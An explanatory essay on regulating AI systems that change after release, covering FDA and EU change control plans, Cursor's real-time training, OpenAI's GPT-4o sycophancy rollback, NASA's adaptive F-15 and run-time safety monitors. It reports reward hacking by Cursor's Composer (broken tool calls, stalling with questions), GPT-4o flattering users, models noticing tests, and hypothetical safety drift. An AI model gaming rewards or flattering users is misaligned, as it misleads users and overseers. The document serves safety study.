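Few manufacturers have used predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, searched FDA databases for AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of the 794 devices they found, 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The FDA authorised the first of these plans in the third quarter of 2023.

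Dabek and colleagues also found a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a modification protocol for 83%, a scheme for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. They found all four for 72%. Of the companies that described how they would notify users, 70% relied on changes to the label or instructions and 30% planned to write to users directly. A doctor who does not reread the instructions could easily miss an update announced there.

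*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* (2026) covers a longer period but a single specialty. It found plans for 34 of the 870 different radiology AI devices listed in FDA records up to April 2026. That is about 4%, but the FDA cleared many of the 870 before plans existed, so the figure does not show that radiology lags behind. Adoption seems to be speeding up, since the FDA cleared 22 of the 34 in 2025 alone. The FDA also recently refused a petition to exempt certain computer-aided detection devices from 510(k) review and pointed to change control plans as its preferred way of handling later changes.

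The reviewers scored the public documentation for each of the 34 plans against eight points drawn from the FDA's guidance. Scores ranged from zero to eight, with an average of five. For nine of the devices, the FDA's public database conflicted with the device's summary, and the reviewers had to resolve the conflicts by hand. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or specified how much drift would trigger retraining.

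The plans themselves may well contain these details, because the FDA lets companies keep trade secrets out of public documents. But a hospital deciding whether to buy the device cannot tell. For a fixed device, the hospital can at least read how the current version performed when the FDA reviewed it. For a device with a plan, it also needs to know what could make the device change and what would stop a bad change, which is often missing information.

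Low uptake does not prove that the idea has failed. Some manufacturers may not be planning any changes that would need a submission, and a plan requires extra work before it brings any benefit. Dabek and colleagues found that companies with differing levels of experience had got plans authorised, which suggests that the procedure is not only usable by experts. They conclude that some barriers remain unidentified.

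### The European Union

The EU's AI Act addresses planned changes to all high-risk systems, including many outside medicine. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change, made after the system goes on the market, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

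Article 43(4) also covers systems that continue to learn in service. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation at the first assessment. Providers could therefore let a system learn within limits they set at the start.

The protection this offers depends on who checks those limits. An independent organisation called a notified body reviews medical devices above the lowest risk class. For most other high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, the provider assesses its own system, so the planned changes may get no outside review.

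None of this affects medical devices in practice yet. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) explain in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments the EU adopted in July 2026, postpones the high-risk requirements for devices until August 2028. The package also allows the European Commission to relax requirements that device law already covers equally well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the details.

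Medical devices must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, under which an update may count as a significant change and require a new assessment even if the AI Act would treat it as planned. Freyer and colleagues report that the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell devices with a static model. In December 2025 the Commission proposed adding change control plans to the regulation. A manufacturer would submit the plan with its original application and could then make the listed changes without a new authorisation. The European Parliament and the Council must still agree, and Freyer and colleagues expect adoption in 2027 or 2028.

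### The UK, Canada, Singapore and Japan

The UK and Canada have developed the idea alongside the United States. Their regulators and the FDA published joint principles for change control plans in October 2023, and *Emerging Trends in National Artificial Intelligence Governance for Health* (Leal, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes all three as pioneers. Singapore introduced a similar scheme, the Change Management Program, in December 2024 for medical software in general, including software that uses machine learning.

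Japan legislated earlier than the United States, with a 2019 amendment to its device law that created a procedure called IDATEN. Under IDATEN, the regulator confirms a manufacturer's plan for future improvements, and the manufacturer can then make each one by notifying the regulator, without seeking a new approval. The Japanese regulator therefore has a record of every change as it happens, whereas a US manufacturer using its plan generally documents the change in its own quality system.

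### Changes that nobody foresaw

A plan covers only changes that someone thought of beforehand, which is an obvious weakness. Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, say that manufacturers of innovative AI devices often cannot anticipate the changes they will need. They add that manufacturers' experience in the United States shows that a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept.

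The objection is right about new kinds of change. If researchers discovered that a blood test greatly improved the diagnosis of lung fibrosis, IMVARIA could not add it to Fibresolve under a plan that mentions only age, sex and lung capacity. It would have to apply again, just as it would without a plan, so the plan would neither help nor do harm in this case.

The objection is weaker for retraining. A manufacturer can plan to retrain on next year's scans without knowing what the model will learn from them, because the plan only has to describe the type of data, the method and the test. The plan can therefore allow for some surprises, provided that the test would detect a harmful one.

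That condition is much harder to meet for a general-purpose system. A medical device has a narrow purpose, and a few measures capture most of what matters about its accuracy. Suppose CodeBot's developer had a plan that allowed the assistant to learn each user's programming style, and the protocol tested whether users accepted more of its suggestions. CodeBot could pass every time while gradually becoming more likely to comply with requests for malware, because nobody expected a change in style to affect refusals. The developer could add tests of refusals, but would still have to guess which other safety behaviours could change.

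The FDA has little experience with systems of this kind. Its officials said in the webinar that the guidance applies to generative AI but contains no specific recommendations for it. The Congressional Research Service reported that, as of June 2026, the agency did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. Freyer and colleagues conclude that the proposed European plans would not accommodate open-ended learning, or agents that consult databases other people keep updating.

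It is also unclear whether any authorised plan lets a device learn in use without a person approving each update. The guidance lets manufacturers ask for this. When the December 2024 edition came out, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices then on the market were locked. Fibresolve does not learn in use either, since its developers built and tested version 2 before releasing it. Most of the changes in the radiology plans involve retraining, wider compatibility or improvements to the algorithm, which a company can do between releases. But the public summaries are too incomplete to rule out an exception.

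Even with permission to update, a device could learn only as fast as feedback on its accuracy became available. In the group of patients used to test Fibresolve, the median time from first assessment to final diagnosis was 213 days. A version that updated itself every night would have to learn either from cases typically first assessed about seven months earlier or from provisional diagnoses that might be wrong.

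## The view that every update should pass a staged release

Fibresolve's developers typically had to wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, but a programmer usually reacts to a bad edit from a coding assistant within the hour. Feedback that fast lets the assistant's developer retrain and release it several times a day, far faster than any regulator could review the results. The staged-release view is that each update should instead go through a fixed series of tests, first on stored data, then on live requests with the answers hidden from users, and then on a small share of users. The developer keeps the old version ready throughout.

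Supporters agree with the strict view that every new version needs its own evidence, but they let some of that evidence come from real use, so some people will use a version before its developer knows how well it works. In return, the developer does not have to predict what an update will change, as it would under a change control plan. The tests measure the new version's behaviour whatever caused it to change, though someone still has to choose what to measure.

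### The stages

| Stage | What the developer does | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data | Gathers and filters records of use and users' reactions | Corrupted records, spam and coordinated attempts to teach bad behaviour |
| Train a candidate | Updates a copy and leaves the version in service alone | Training that has gone wrong, such as a collapse into one kind of answer |
| Regression tests | Runs the candidate on stored tasks that earlier versions handled well | Lost abilities, and lost safety behaviours if they have their own tests |
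| Unseen run | Sends real requests to both versions but shows users only the current version's answers | Crashes, slow responses and bad answers to requests that no test author thought of |
| Small share | Gives the candidate to a few per cent of users | Bad reactions from users, and problems that develop over several turns |
| Wider release | Raises the share in steps and pauses at each | Rarer faults, and trouble in groups that the small share missed |
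| Rollback | Restores the old version if a measure crosses a preset limit | No new faults, but it shortens the harm from those already found |

Engineers often call the unseen run a shadow deployment. It works well for a model that only gives answers. An agent is harder to test this way because the two versions cannot both issue the same refund, so the developer has to block or simulate the candidate's actions. The candidate also never gets a reply from the user, so the developer sees only its next step.

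OpenAI uses a similar method, which it calls Deployment Simulation, on past conversations. It removes the old model's answer from a recent conversation, has the candidate write a new one, looks for new kinds of failure and estimates how often each will occur. After release it measures the same rates in live traffic to check its forecasts. In tests with GPT-5 models, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, compared with 54% for standard benchmarks, according to the news site AlgeriaTech. AlgeriaTech also says the replays exposed a misbehaviour in GPT-5.1, "calculator hacking", that traditional testing had missed. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often in replays as in real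 use. Replay is therefore useful against the problem Barez raised with CodeBot, which might behave differently when a request looks like a test.

*OneLatent* (2026) describes a week-long trial in September 2026 in which Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, used a new advertising recommender for 5% of the traffic in one part of the app and kept the existing system for another 5%. Because both systems ran on the same days, a holiday or news event would affect them equally. Advertising spending rose by 5.2%, and Kuaishou then moved all traffic to the new system. The reported results cover impressions, spending and estimated revenue, which would not show whether people saw more misleading advertisements under the new system.

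A rollback works best if someone has set the limit that triggers it beforehand. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe the alerts at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Engineers there treat any unexplained tool error as a bug, so they get an alert when the rate of such errors passes a fixed threshold. For normal errors, such as a search that times out in a huge codebase, the alert depends on how far the rate has risen above what is usual for that tool and model.

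### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, partly on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (reinforcement learning), by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that can deploy a new version every five hours. *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL* dates their post to 26 March 2026. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights and runs the result through its test suites. If the tests show no significant regression, it deploys the new version.

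The speed helps training because reinforcement learning works best when the data come from the same version that the developer is training. With older data, training is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. A week-long trial like Kuaishou's would last as long as 33 five-hour cycles, so Cursor could not run one for every version without its training data becoming outdated. Jackson and colleagues do not describe running each version out of users' sight first or releasing it to gradually more users. The regression suite is therefore the main safeguard against a bad update reaching users.

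The most important part of that suite is CursorBench, which Cursor builds from its own engineers' sessions. Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the company traces finished code back to the request that produced it, which provides a task and a known good answer. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median task requires changing 181 lines of code from a 390-character description, whereas two widely used public benchmarks have medians of 7 to 10 lines. The tasks are realistic for a professional programmer, but they are probably a weaker guide to what beginners or people who want malware ask for. Cursor replaces the tasks every few months, which also limits how much value the suite loses through repeated use.

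Jain acknowledges that stored tests miss some regressions, such as code that a grader marks as correct but that developers find worse to work with. Cursor therefore also runs A/B tests, in which different users get different versions over the same period. Jackson and colleagues report these results for Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
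| Delay before a response | −10.3% |

Cursor judges dissatisfaction by having a language model read the user's next message. Pasting in an error message suggests that the agent failed, while moving on to another feature suggests that it succeeded. The improvements are plausible but small, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or confidence intervals. Cursor has since released Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, so the figures describe an old version. None of the three measures would detect a rise in insecure code, because a programmer who does not notice a security flaw will leave the code in place, and Cursor will count the edit as a success.

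### Two ways of avoiding a bad reward

Reinforcement learning can produce reward hacking, in which a model gets a higher reward without doing the job better. Both examples that Jackson and colleagues describe involve avoiding a penalty. The arithmetic is easiest to see in Tab, an earlier Cursor model that suggests a programmer's next edit and went through a similar cycle every one and a half to two hours.

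Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor wanted Tab to make fewer suggestions, and the new model made 21% fewer. Its acceptance rate was 28% higher in relative terms, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) while being interrupted about a fifth less often.

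Composer developed a fault by learning to avoid a penalty in a similar way. It reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls, and Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the call was invalid. A real attempt at a hard task would probably bring a negative reward, while a broken call brought none, so Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues do not say how they discovered the problem, but the kind of tool-error alerts that Heule and Katz describe could have revealed it.

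In the other exploit, which looked more like good behaviour, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written. Some clarifying questions are useful, but the reward never made asking another one worse than making an edit, and the share of responses containing edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

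Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder for a model to get away with, because real users who need working code will object to cheating that would just earn a higher score in a simulation. This is a fair point about broken tool calls and endless questions, which annoy people, but users are no protection against faults they enjoy. The argument is less reassuring about the regression tests, because versions with the annoying habits had presumably passed them and reached users. By contrast, when Cursor trained Composer 2 in simulation, it saw the model leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments and could add a reward against this before release.

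### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how the update came to be released despite these faults.

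The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the ratings probably made the problem worse. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier the same week, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback.

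The combined version generally did well on OpenAI's stored tests, including tests of behaviour, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model said that this one "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back on the testers' impressions alone. It released the update because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

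The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it uses the same ratings to judge A/B tests, so a model that has learned to win approval by agreeing with people will do well in both training and testing. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a similar overlap at Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, which uses clicks as a reward in daily updates to the model that suggests searches. In a ten-day trial, the daily updates brought more clicks, which shows that the training worked but not that the suggestions were more useful. A thirty-day trial of the whole system also measured purchases and whether users came back within seven days. Misleading suggestions are less likely to improve those figures, which a developer cannot collect in five hours.

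OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day, which left little time to find problems before everyone had the new version. By Sunday, feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap. On Monday they began the full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would treat behaviour problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence against a version is testers' judgement. It added tests for sycophancy, promised better A/B measures and planned an optional early trial of some updates to get direct feedback from volunteers. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. Giving more weight to testers' judgement is probably the most important change,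 because testers may notice faults that nobody has thought to measure and that a sycophancy test would miss.

The rollback was quick because OpenAI had kept the old version and ran the service itself. But the rollback could not undo anything users had done on the model's advice. Businesses that build on someone else's model may find it harder to go back. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports a survey of people working on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Among those whose company had replaced the model in a working application, 70% said it took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13% said almost no effort. These figures are for deliberate replacements, which are usually larger changes than an update. But a company that has reworked its application around a new version cannot return to the old one just by changing a setting.

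### What a small trial can miss

GPT-4o's sycophancy was common, and OpenAI missed it because it was not measuring it. A rare harm can escape even when the developer is looking for exactly the right thing. Suppose an update causes a serious harm once in every 100,000 sessions, and the developer tries it on 10,000 sessions. The chance of seeing the harm at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

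So the trial will reveal no instance of the harm about nine times in ten. The developer would need about 300,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

One occurrence of a harm would not show that the update caused it, because the old version might occasionally cause the same harm. If the old rate was one in 100,000 sessions and the update doubled it, the developer would need roughly 2.3 million sessions on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A small product may not get that many sessions before its next update.

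Large products have the opposite difficulty. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 at 500 million. If each had one session a week, a 1% trial would include 5 million sessions and about fifty cases of the harm. OpenAI would then have to find those fifty conversations, and a full release would cause about 5,000 cases a week until it did. Replaying old conversations helps because it exposes no users to the harm. According to AlgeriaTech, OpenAI replayed 1.3 million conversations, and a single candidate model run on all of them would be expected to produce the harm about thirteen times. That assumes the harm appears in one answer. Replaying single answers will probably miss harm that builds up as user and model respond to each other.

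Staged releases can also miss harms that take time to appear. An attacker might find a flaw in a program months after an agent wrote it, and by then a developer on Cursor's schedule could have released hundreds of newer versions of the agent. Developers therefore have to look for rare, severe or delayed harms before release, for example by writing tests to provoke them. Relying on a trial to reveal these harms would expose the public to them.

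### What an old safety argument can still support

Repeating a full assessment for every update would be safest but is often too slow. In 2023, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues proposed in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* that a developer work out which parts of the old safety case a retrained component can keep, and reassess only the rest. They took the idea from transfer learning, in which engineers keep some layers of a neural network fixed and retrain the others on new data.

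The developer first builds the component and its safety case, then looks through the case for assumptions that could stop being true and sets up a monitor for each. In one of Picardi and colleagues' examples, a component recognises a certain kind of object with 87% accuracy and encounters one about every ten hours, so it makes a mistake about once in 77 hours. If it starts to encounter the object every hour, it will make a mistake about every eight hours, even though the component has not changed. A monitor that counts how often the component reports the object could reveal this.

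When a monitor raises an alarm, or the developer wants to improve the model, people who understand the safety case assess what the change affects. They may restrict where the system operates instead of retraining it. If they choose retraining, they try to find a method that keeps as much of the old safety argument valid as possible. The developer then retrains the component, redoes the affected parts of the safety case and updates the monitors.

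Another of their examples is a speech recogniser trained only on adult voices. Suppose its developer now wants it to understand children, and retrains only the last few layers. The argument that the adult recordings were accurate and well labelled still holds, because those recordings haven't changed. The children's recordings need their own argument. The developer would also have to rerun the old tests on adult speech, since it too passes through the retrained layers, and replace the monitor that used to raise an alarm at a child's voice.

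The arguments about old data and requirements carry over fairly easily, but the results of testing the whole component mostly do not. Picardi and colleagues warn that even a small change in the training data can affect a model unpredictably. They consider only offline retraining, and acknowledge that they have no strategy yet for partly re-assuring a model that learns incrementally. Composer would be a particularly hard case because Cursor adjusts all of the model's weights in each cycle, so there are no fixed layers to justify reusing an old argument, and a five-hour schedule gives experts little time to judge what each change affects.

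## The view that learning should be confined to limited parts of the system

When every part of a model can change, as in Composer, little of the safety argument for one version applies to the next. A developer can avoid this problem through bounded adaptation, which means deciding beforehand which parts of a system may learn and how much that learning may change it. Assessors then examine everything the system could become within those limits, so they do not have to examine each new version.

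Unlike the strict view, this one lets a system change in service before anyone has tested the result. Its supporters therefore have to show that every version within the limits is acceptable, which is a much stronger claim than that one version is. They can usually show this only if the limits are tight or the learning part is simple.

### Three kinds of limit

The most obvious limit is on which parts may change. A developer might freeze a model's weights but let the system adjust an alarm threshold, write to a memory or train an adapter (a small set of extra weights that corrects the frozen model's computations). This makes learning easier to undo, because the developer can detach the adapter or wipe the memory. But it guarantees little about behaviour. If nurses keep silencing a hospital alarm that learns its own threshold, the alarm may stop sounding altogether, although only one number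 has changed. Memory alone also weakened the refusals of Shao and colleagues' coding agent.

A developer can also limit how much a part can change, for example by keeping the alarm's threshold between two fixed values. Or the developer can limit the system's outputs, whatever it has learned. An insulin pump could learn a patient's daily pattern while a separate, fixed component kept it from exceeding a set hourly dose.

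Suppose a fixed classifier estimates a patient's risk of a complication, and a hospital wants to adjust the estimate to its own patients. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). The developer allows a learned adjustment a, which must stay between −0.5 and 0.5:

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + a

If the classifier gives a risk of 10%, the log-odds are about −2.20. The adjustment can take them down to −2.70 or up to −1.70, so the final estimate p′ always lies between about 6.3% and 15.5%.

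Assessors can test that whole range before release. If doctors give extra treatment at a risk of 15% or more, learning can change the decision only for patients whose original risk estimate was between about 9.7% and 22.5%. If 60 of 1,000 test patients are in that band, learning can change at most those 60 decisions, and assessors can work out the harm if all 60 changes were wrong. Data drift could later bring more patients into the band, so someone would still have to count them.

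The limit must be measured from the assessed version. If each update could instead move the log-odds by 0.5 from their previous value, ten updates could raise a risk from 10% to 94%.

The limit also prevents some good corrections. If patients like this one turn out to have a 30% risk at the hospital, the estimate will rise no higher than 15.5%, however much evidence the hospital collects.

### NASA's F-15 flights

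In 2006, NASA pilots flew a heavily modified F-15 fighter whose control software learned during flight. The software was meant to help a pilot keep control of a damaged aircraft, although it had no information about what had broken. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, describes how the engineers confined the learning.

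A fixed controller converted the pilot's stick movements into commands meant to make the aircraft respond like an ideal one. Three small neural networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, added corrections to those commands. The networks' weights were the only part of the controller that could learn. The software could adjust them eighty times a second to reduce the gap between the ideal response and the real one. The weights could strengthen or weaken the existing feedback, or link two axes so that, for example, the software countered a roll caused by a pitch command.

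The engineers capped the size of the weights and added "dead zones", which stopped small errors from changing the weights. They set each dead zone at 120% of the errors they had seen during moderately aggressive flying in a simulator. They also restricted the flights to manoeuvres they expected to keep the load on the airframe within 70% of its design limit, although the load on the ailerons occasionally reached 84%.

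The most elaborate protection was a "floating limiter" on the networks' output. It placed a window around the current correction, within which the correction could change at full speed. The window moved slowly, so a network could gradually build up the large, steady correction that a lopsided aircraft needs. A sudden jump reached the edge of the window, where the limiter slowed it down. If the correction stayed at the edge for too long or crossed a fixed outer boundary, the software disengaged the whole research system. The limiter caused no unnecessary disengagements in normal flying, but did disengage the system a few times when pilots flew aggressively.

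To simulate damage, the team froze the left half of the horizontal tail, on which the aircraft relies for both pitch and roll. Pulling the stick back then produced more roll than pitch. Two pilots tried to hold a precise position beside another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best, 10 is worst and anything below 4 is good. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, give these ratings:

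| Where the tail surface froze | Pilot | Learning off | Learning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| At its normal position | A | 3 | 3 |
| At its normal position | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees away | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2 degrees away | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees away | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4 degrees away | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Learning brought no consistent improvement. The pilots' comments suggest that the aircraft generally responded better in pitch, but in two tests pilot B got into a roll oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses reinforce each other.

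Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the weights recorded in flight into a mathematical model of the aircraft and changed them one at a time. They traced most of the odd roll response to a single weight in the pitch network. A weight in the roll network could have offset its effect. In flight that weight stood at −0.15, and when they moved it to its permitted limit of −0.50, the modelled aircraft rolled normally again. Learning had not moved the weight that far because the errors during the oscillation fell within the dead zone, which was meant to keep the networks from learning from trivial errors. The dead zone therefore also prevented the networks from correcting a fault that learning had introduced.

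No weight had exceeded its cap when this happened. The caps limited the networks' weights, but the handling rating could still go from 3 to 7.

The results for another kind of simulated damage, which made the aircraft less stable in pitch, were somewhat better. Pilot A's formation-flying ratings returned to those of the undamaged aircraft, while pilot B found some things better and others worse. However, the damage was milder than the simulator had predicted, which left less for the networks to improve.

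The software's learning is also hard to separate from the pilots'. Pilot A rated the precise part of the task 5 on his first attempt with the frozen tail and 3 on a later flight with the same failure, though the networks were off both times. If they had been on for the later flight, the improvement might have been attributed to them. Bomben and colleagues suggest using guest pilots who have not practised on milder failures.

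They also report that the system needed a lot of tuning before it worked well across the range of flight conditions, and acknowledge that this weakens the promise that it could cope with unforeseen failures. Bounded adaptation in general has the same problem. Engineers choose the limits by imagining what the system will need to learn, so the limits are least reliable when learning would be most useful.

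### What blocked certification

The F-15 was a research aircraft, and an airliner would have needed the FAA's approval. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) reported that, two years after the flights, the FAA had not certified any adaptive flight controls for civil airspace. The paper defines "adaptive" software as software that learns in flight. This excludes gain scheduling, an already common method in which engineers work out and test controller settings for each combination of speed, altitude and configuration, and the computer selects among them. Gain scheduling could be seen as an extreme case of bounded adaptation, in which no learning remains. It cannot handle damage, because an aircraft can break in too many ways for engineers to prepare settings for each.

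Jacklin reviewed DO-178B, the guidance that the FAA then used for flight software, and found that most of it was no harder to satisfy for adaptive systems than for conventional ones. The difficult part was specifying what the software must do, how well it must do it, and which tests would prove it. Engineers had standard measures of how close a conventional controller is to becoming unstable, but no accepted equivalent for one that learns. A manufacturer could still write the required documents, but neither it nor the FAA had an earlier approval to judge them against.

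Learning also becomes less reliable when the controller is performing well, because the remaining errors are mostly sensor noise and the software may adjust its weights to fit it. Engineers can deliberately disturb the aircraft to produce more informative data, though this makes it fly less smoothly, or they can switch learning off when errors are small. Jacklin describes such fixes as difficult to verify, and the dead zones on the F-15 are an example.

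Ten years later, the conference paper *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* (Nguyen, 2018) reported that there was still no certified adaptive flight control software in commercial airspace. Nguyen listed much the same gaps and warned that capping the learned values makes a controller more robust but worse at following commands, and that the controller may still become unstable if the aircraft changes enough. The caps may therefore reduce performance without providing the proof of stability that certification needs.

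### Run-time assurance

Engineers can avoid certifying the learning part of a system if they can certify a mechanism that overrides it. In run-time assurance, a monitor checks what the main controller is about to do and passes control to a simpler, verified backup if the action would be unsafe. This two-controller version is called the Simplex architecture.

The main controller can even be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. It did this without any information about why the pilot was diving, and a monitor can likewise oversee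 a learning controller without any information about what the controller has learned.

The monitor has to act while the backup can still prevent an accident. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish states that break no rule now from states that are safe, meaning that the backup can keep the system from ever breaking one. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not crashed, but it is not safe. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the Simplex rule in roughly this form:

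u = u_main if the next state under u_main is safe; otherwise u = u_backup

Here u is the command that reaches the machine. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 28 metres from a wall, and its backup can brake at 8 metres per second squared. The backup needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop the car. The learned controller commands a constant speed and the monitor checks ten times a second, so the car moves 2 metres between checks. The monitor allows the first step because it leaves the car 26 metres from the wall, which is still enough room to stop. A second step would leave only 24 metres, so the monitor overrides the learned controller and the backup brakes, stopping the car one metre from the wall.

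If the monitor and backup are sound, this protection holds for any main controller, and engineers do not have to verify the monitor and backup again when the main controller changes. This makes run-time assurance unusually well suited to learning systems. Still, Hobbs and colleagues regard it as extra protection and think engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

The guarantee depends on how accurately the physical world is described. On an icy road the same car might brake at 2 metres per second squared and need 100 metres to stop, so a monitor that assumed a dry road would act far too late. Engineers can plan for the worst conditions, but the monitor will then intervene more often when conditions are good. It is also hard to calculate every safe state of a complex machine, and the usual methods may rule out many states that are safe.

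The backup must be able to bring the machine to a safe state. A car can usually stop, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, perhaps circling at a safe height. Switching to the backup can also be dangerous. NASA ruled out larger simulated failures on the F-15 because suddenly returning to the ordinary controls would have jolted the aircraft too much.

The F-15 team also found that some hazards are hard to monitor. They wanted an onboard program to calculate the loads on the airframe and act as a safety monitor, but it needed more memory than the flight computer had. Bomben and colleagues later concluded that the program would not have been accurate enough anyway.

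*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (ASTM F3269-21, 2021) sets out how to build such a system. ASTM, an international standards body, wrote it mainly for drones. According to the standard, one benefit is that a manufacturer can upgrade the unverified function after certification with little change to the approval. The appendices cover a machine-learning autopilot and a neural network that adapts a drone's flight controls.

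In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the main requirements as they stood shortly before publication. The monitor, the switch and the backup must meet the level of assurance that the learned function would have needed by itself. Designers must also show "coverage", meaning that in every condition where the learned function operates, a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a backup can keep the aircraft safe. If a learned autopilot can fly at 60 knots but the backup works only above 80, the designers must either build a better backup or forbid flight below 80.

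An FAA software specialist contributed the industry standard's example of a machine-learning autopilot that keeps learning in flight. If the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, the monitor switches to a backup. The pilot can also disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand. This approach could be a route to approval for the "learning AI" that the FAA's 2024 roadmap postponed, though the example is not a certified product.

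A monitor can prevent only the harms its designers built it to detect. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that monitors in self-driving research mostly deal with immediate dangers, such as collisions or leaving the road. A learned planner could avoid these and still choose a route that leaves the car without enough charge to finish its journey.

### Language models

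Run-time assurance transfers fairly well to the actions of a language-model agent. For example, if the payment system rejects any refund above $50 and allows only twenty a day, the customer-service agent that learned to offer unrequested refunds can refund at most $1,000 a day, whatever it has learned. The agent must not be able to change the payment system's rules, and stopping must be safe. Stopping is not always safe, because an agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

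*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar arrangement for robots and vehicles that use large models. The model would help interpret scenes and propose plans but would not control the machine directly, and the system would also have a monitor and a verified backup controller. The paper recommends this because formal verification of the large model itself scales badly and nobody can fully specify what such an open-ended component should do.

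Limits on text are much harder to set. The car's monitor relies on an equation for stopping distance, but no equation determines whether a passage of code is malware. A developer can put a separate, frozen filter between the model and the user, with refusal as the backup, but the filter will make mistakes. Learning can make those mistakes more common, because if the filter misses a certain style of harmful answer and users reward the answers that reach them, the model will tend to learn that style.

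The limit from the risk example does not help much here either. Suppose a developer keeps the original model as a reference and prevents learning from raising the log-probability of any next token by more than 0.1, which allows its probability to rise by about 10%. Over a 200-token answer, these increases can add up to 20, making the whole answer up to e^20, or about 485 million, times as likely. An answer that the original model would give once in a billion attempts could then appear almost half the time.

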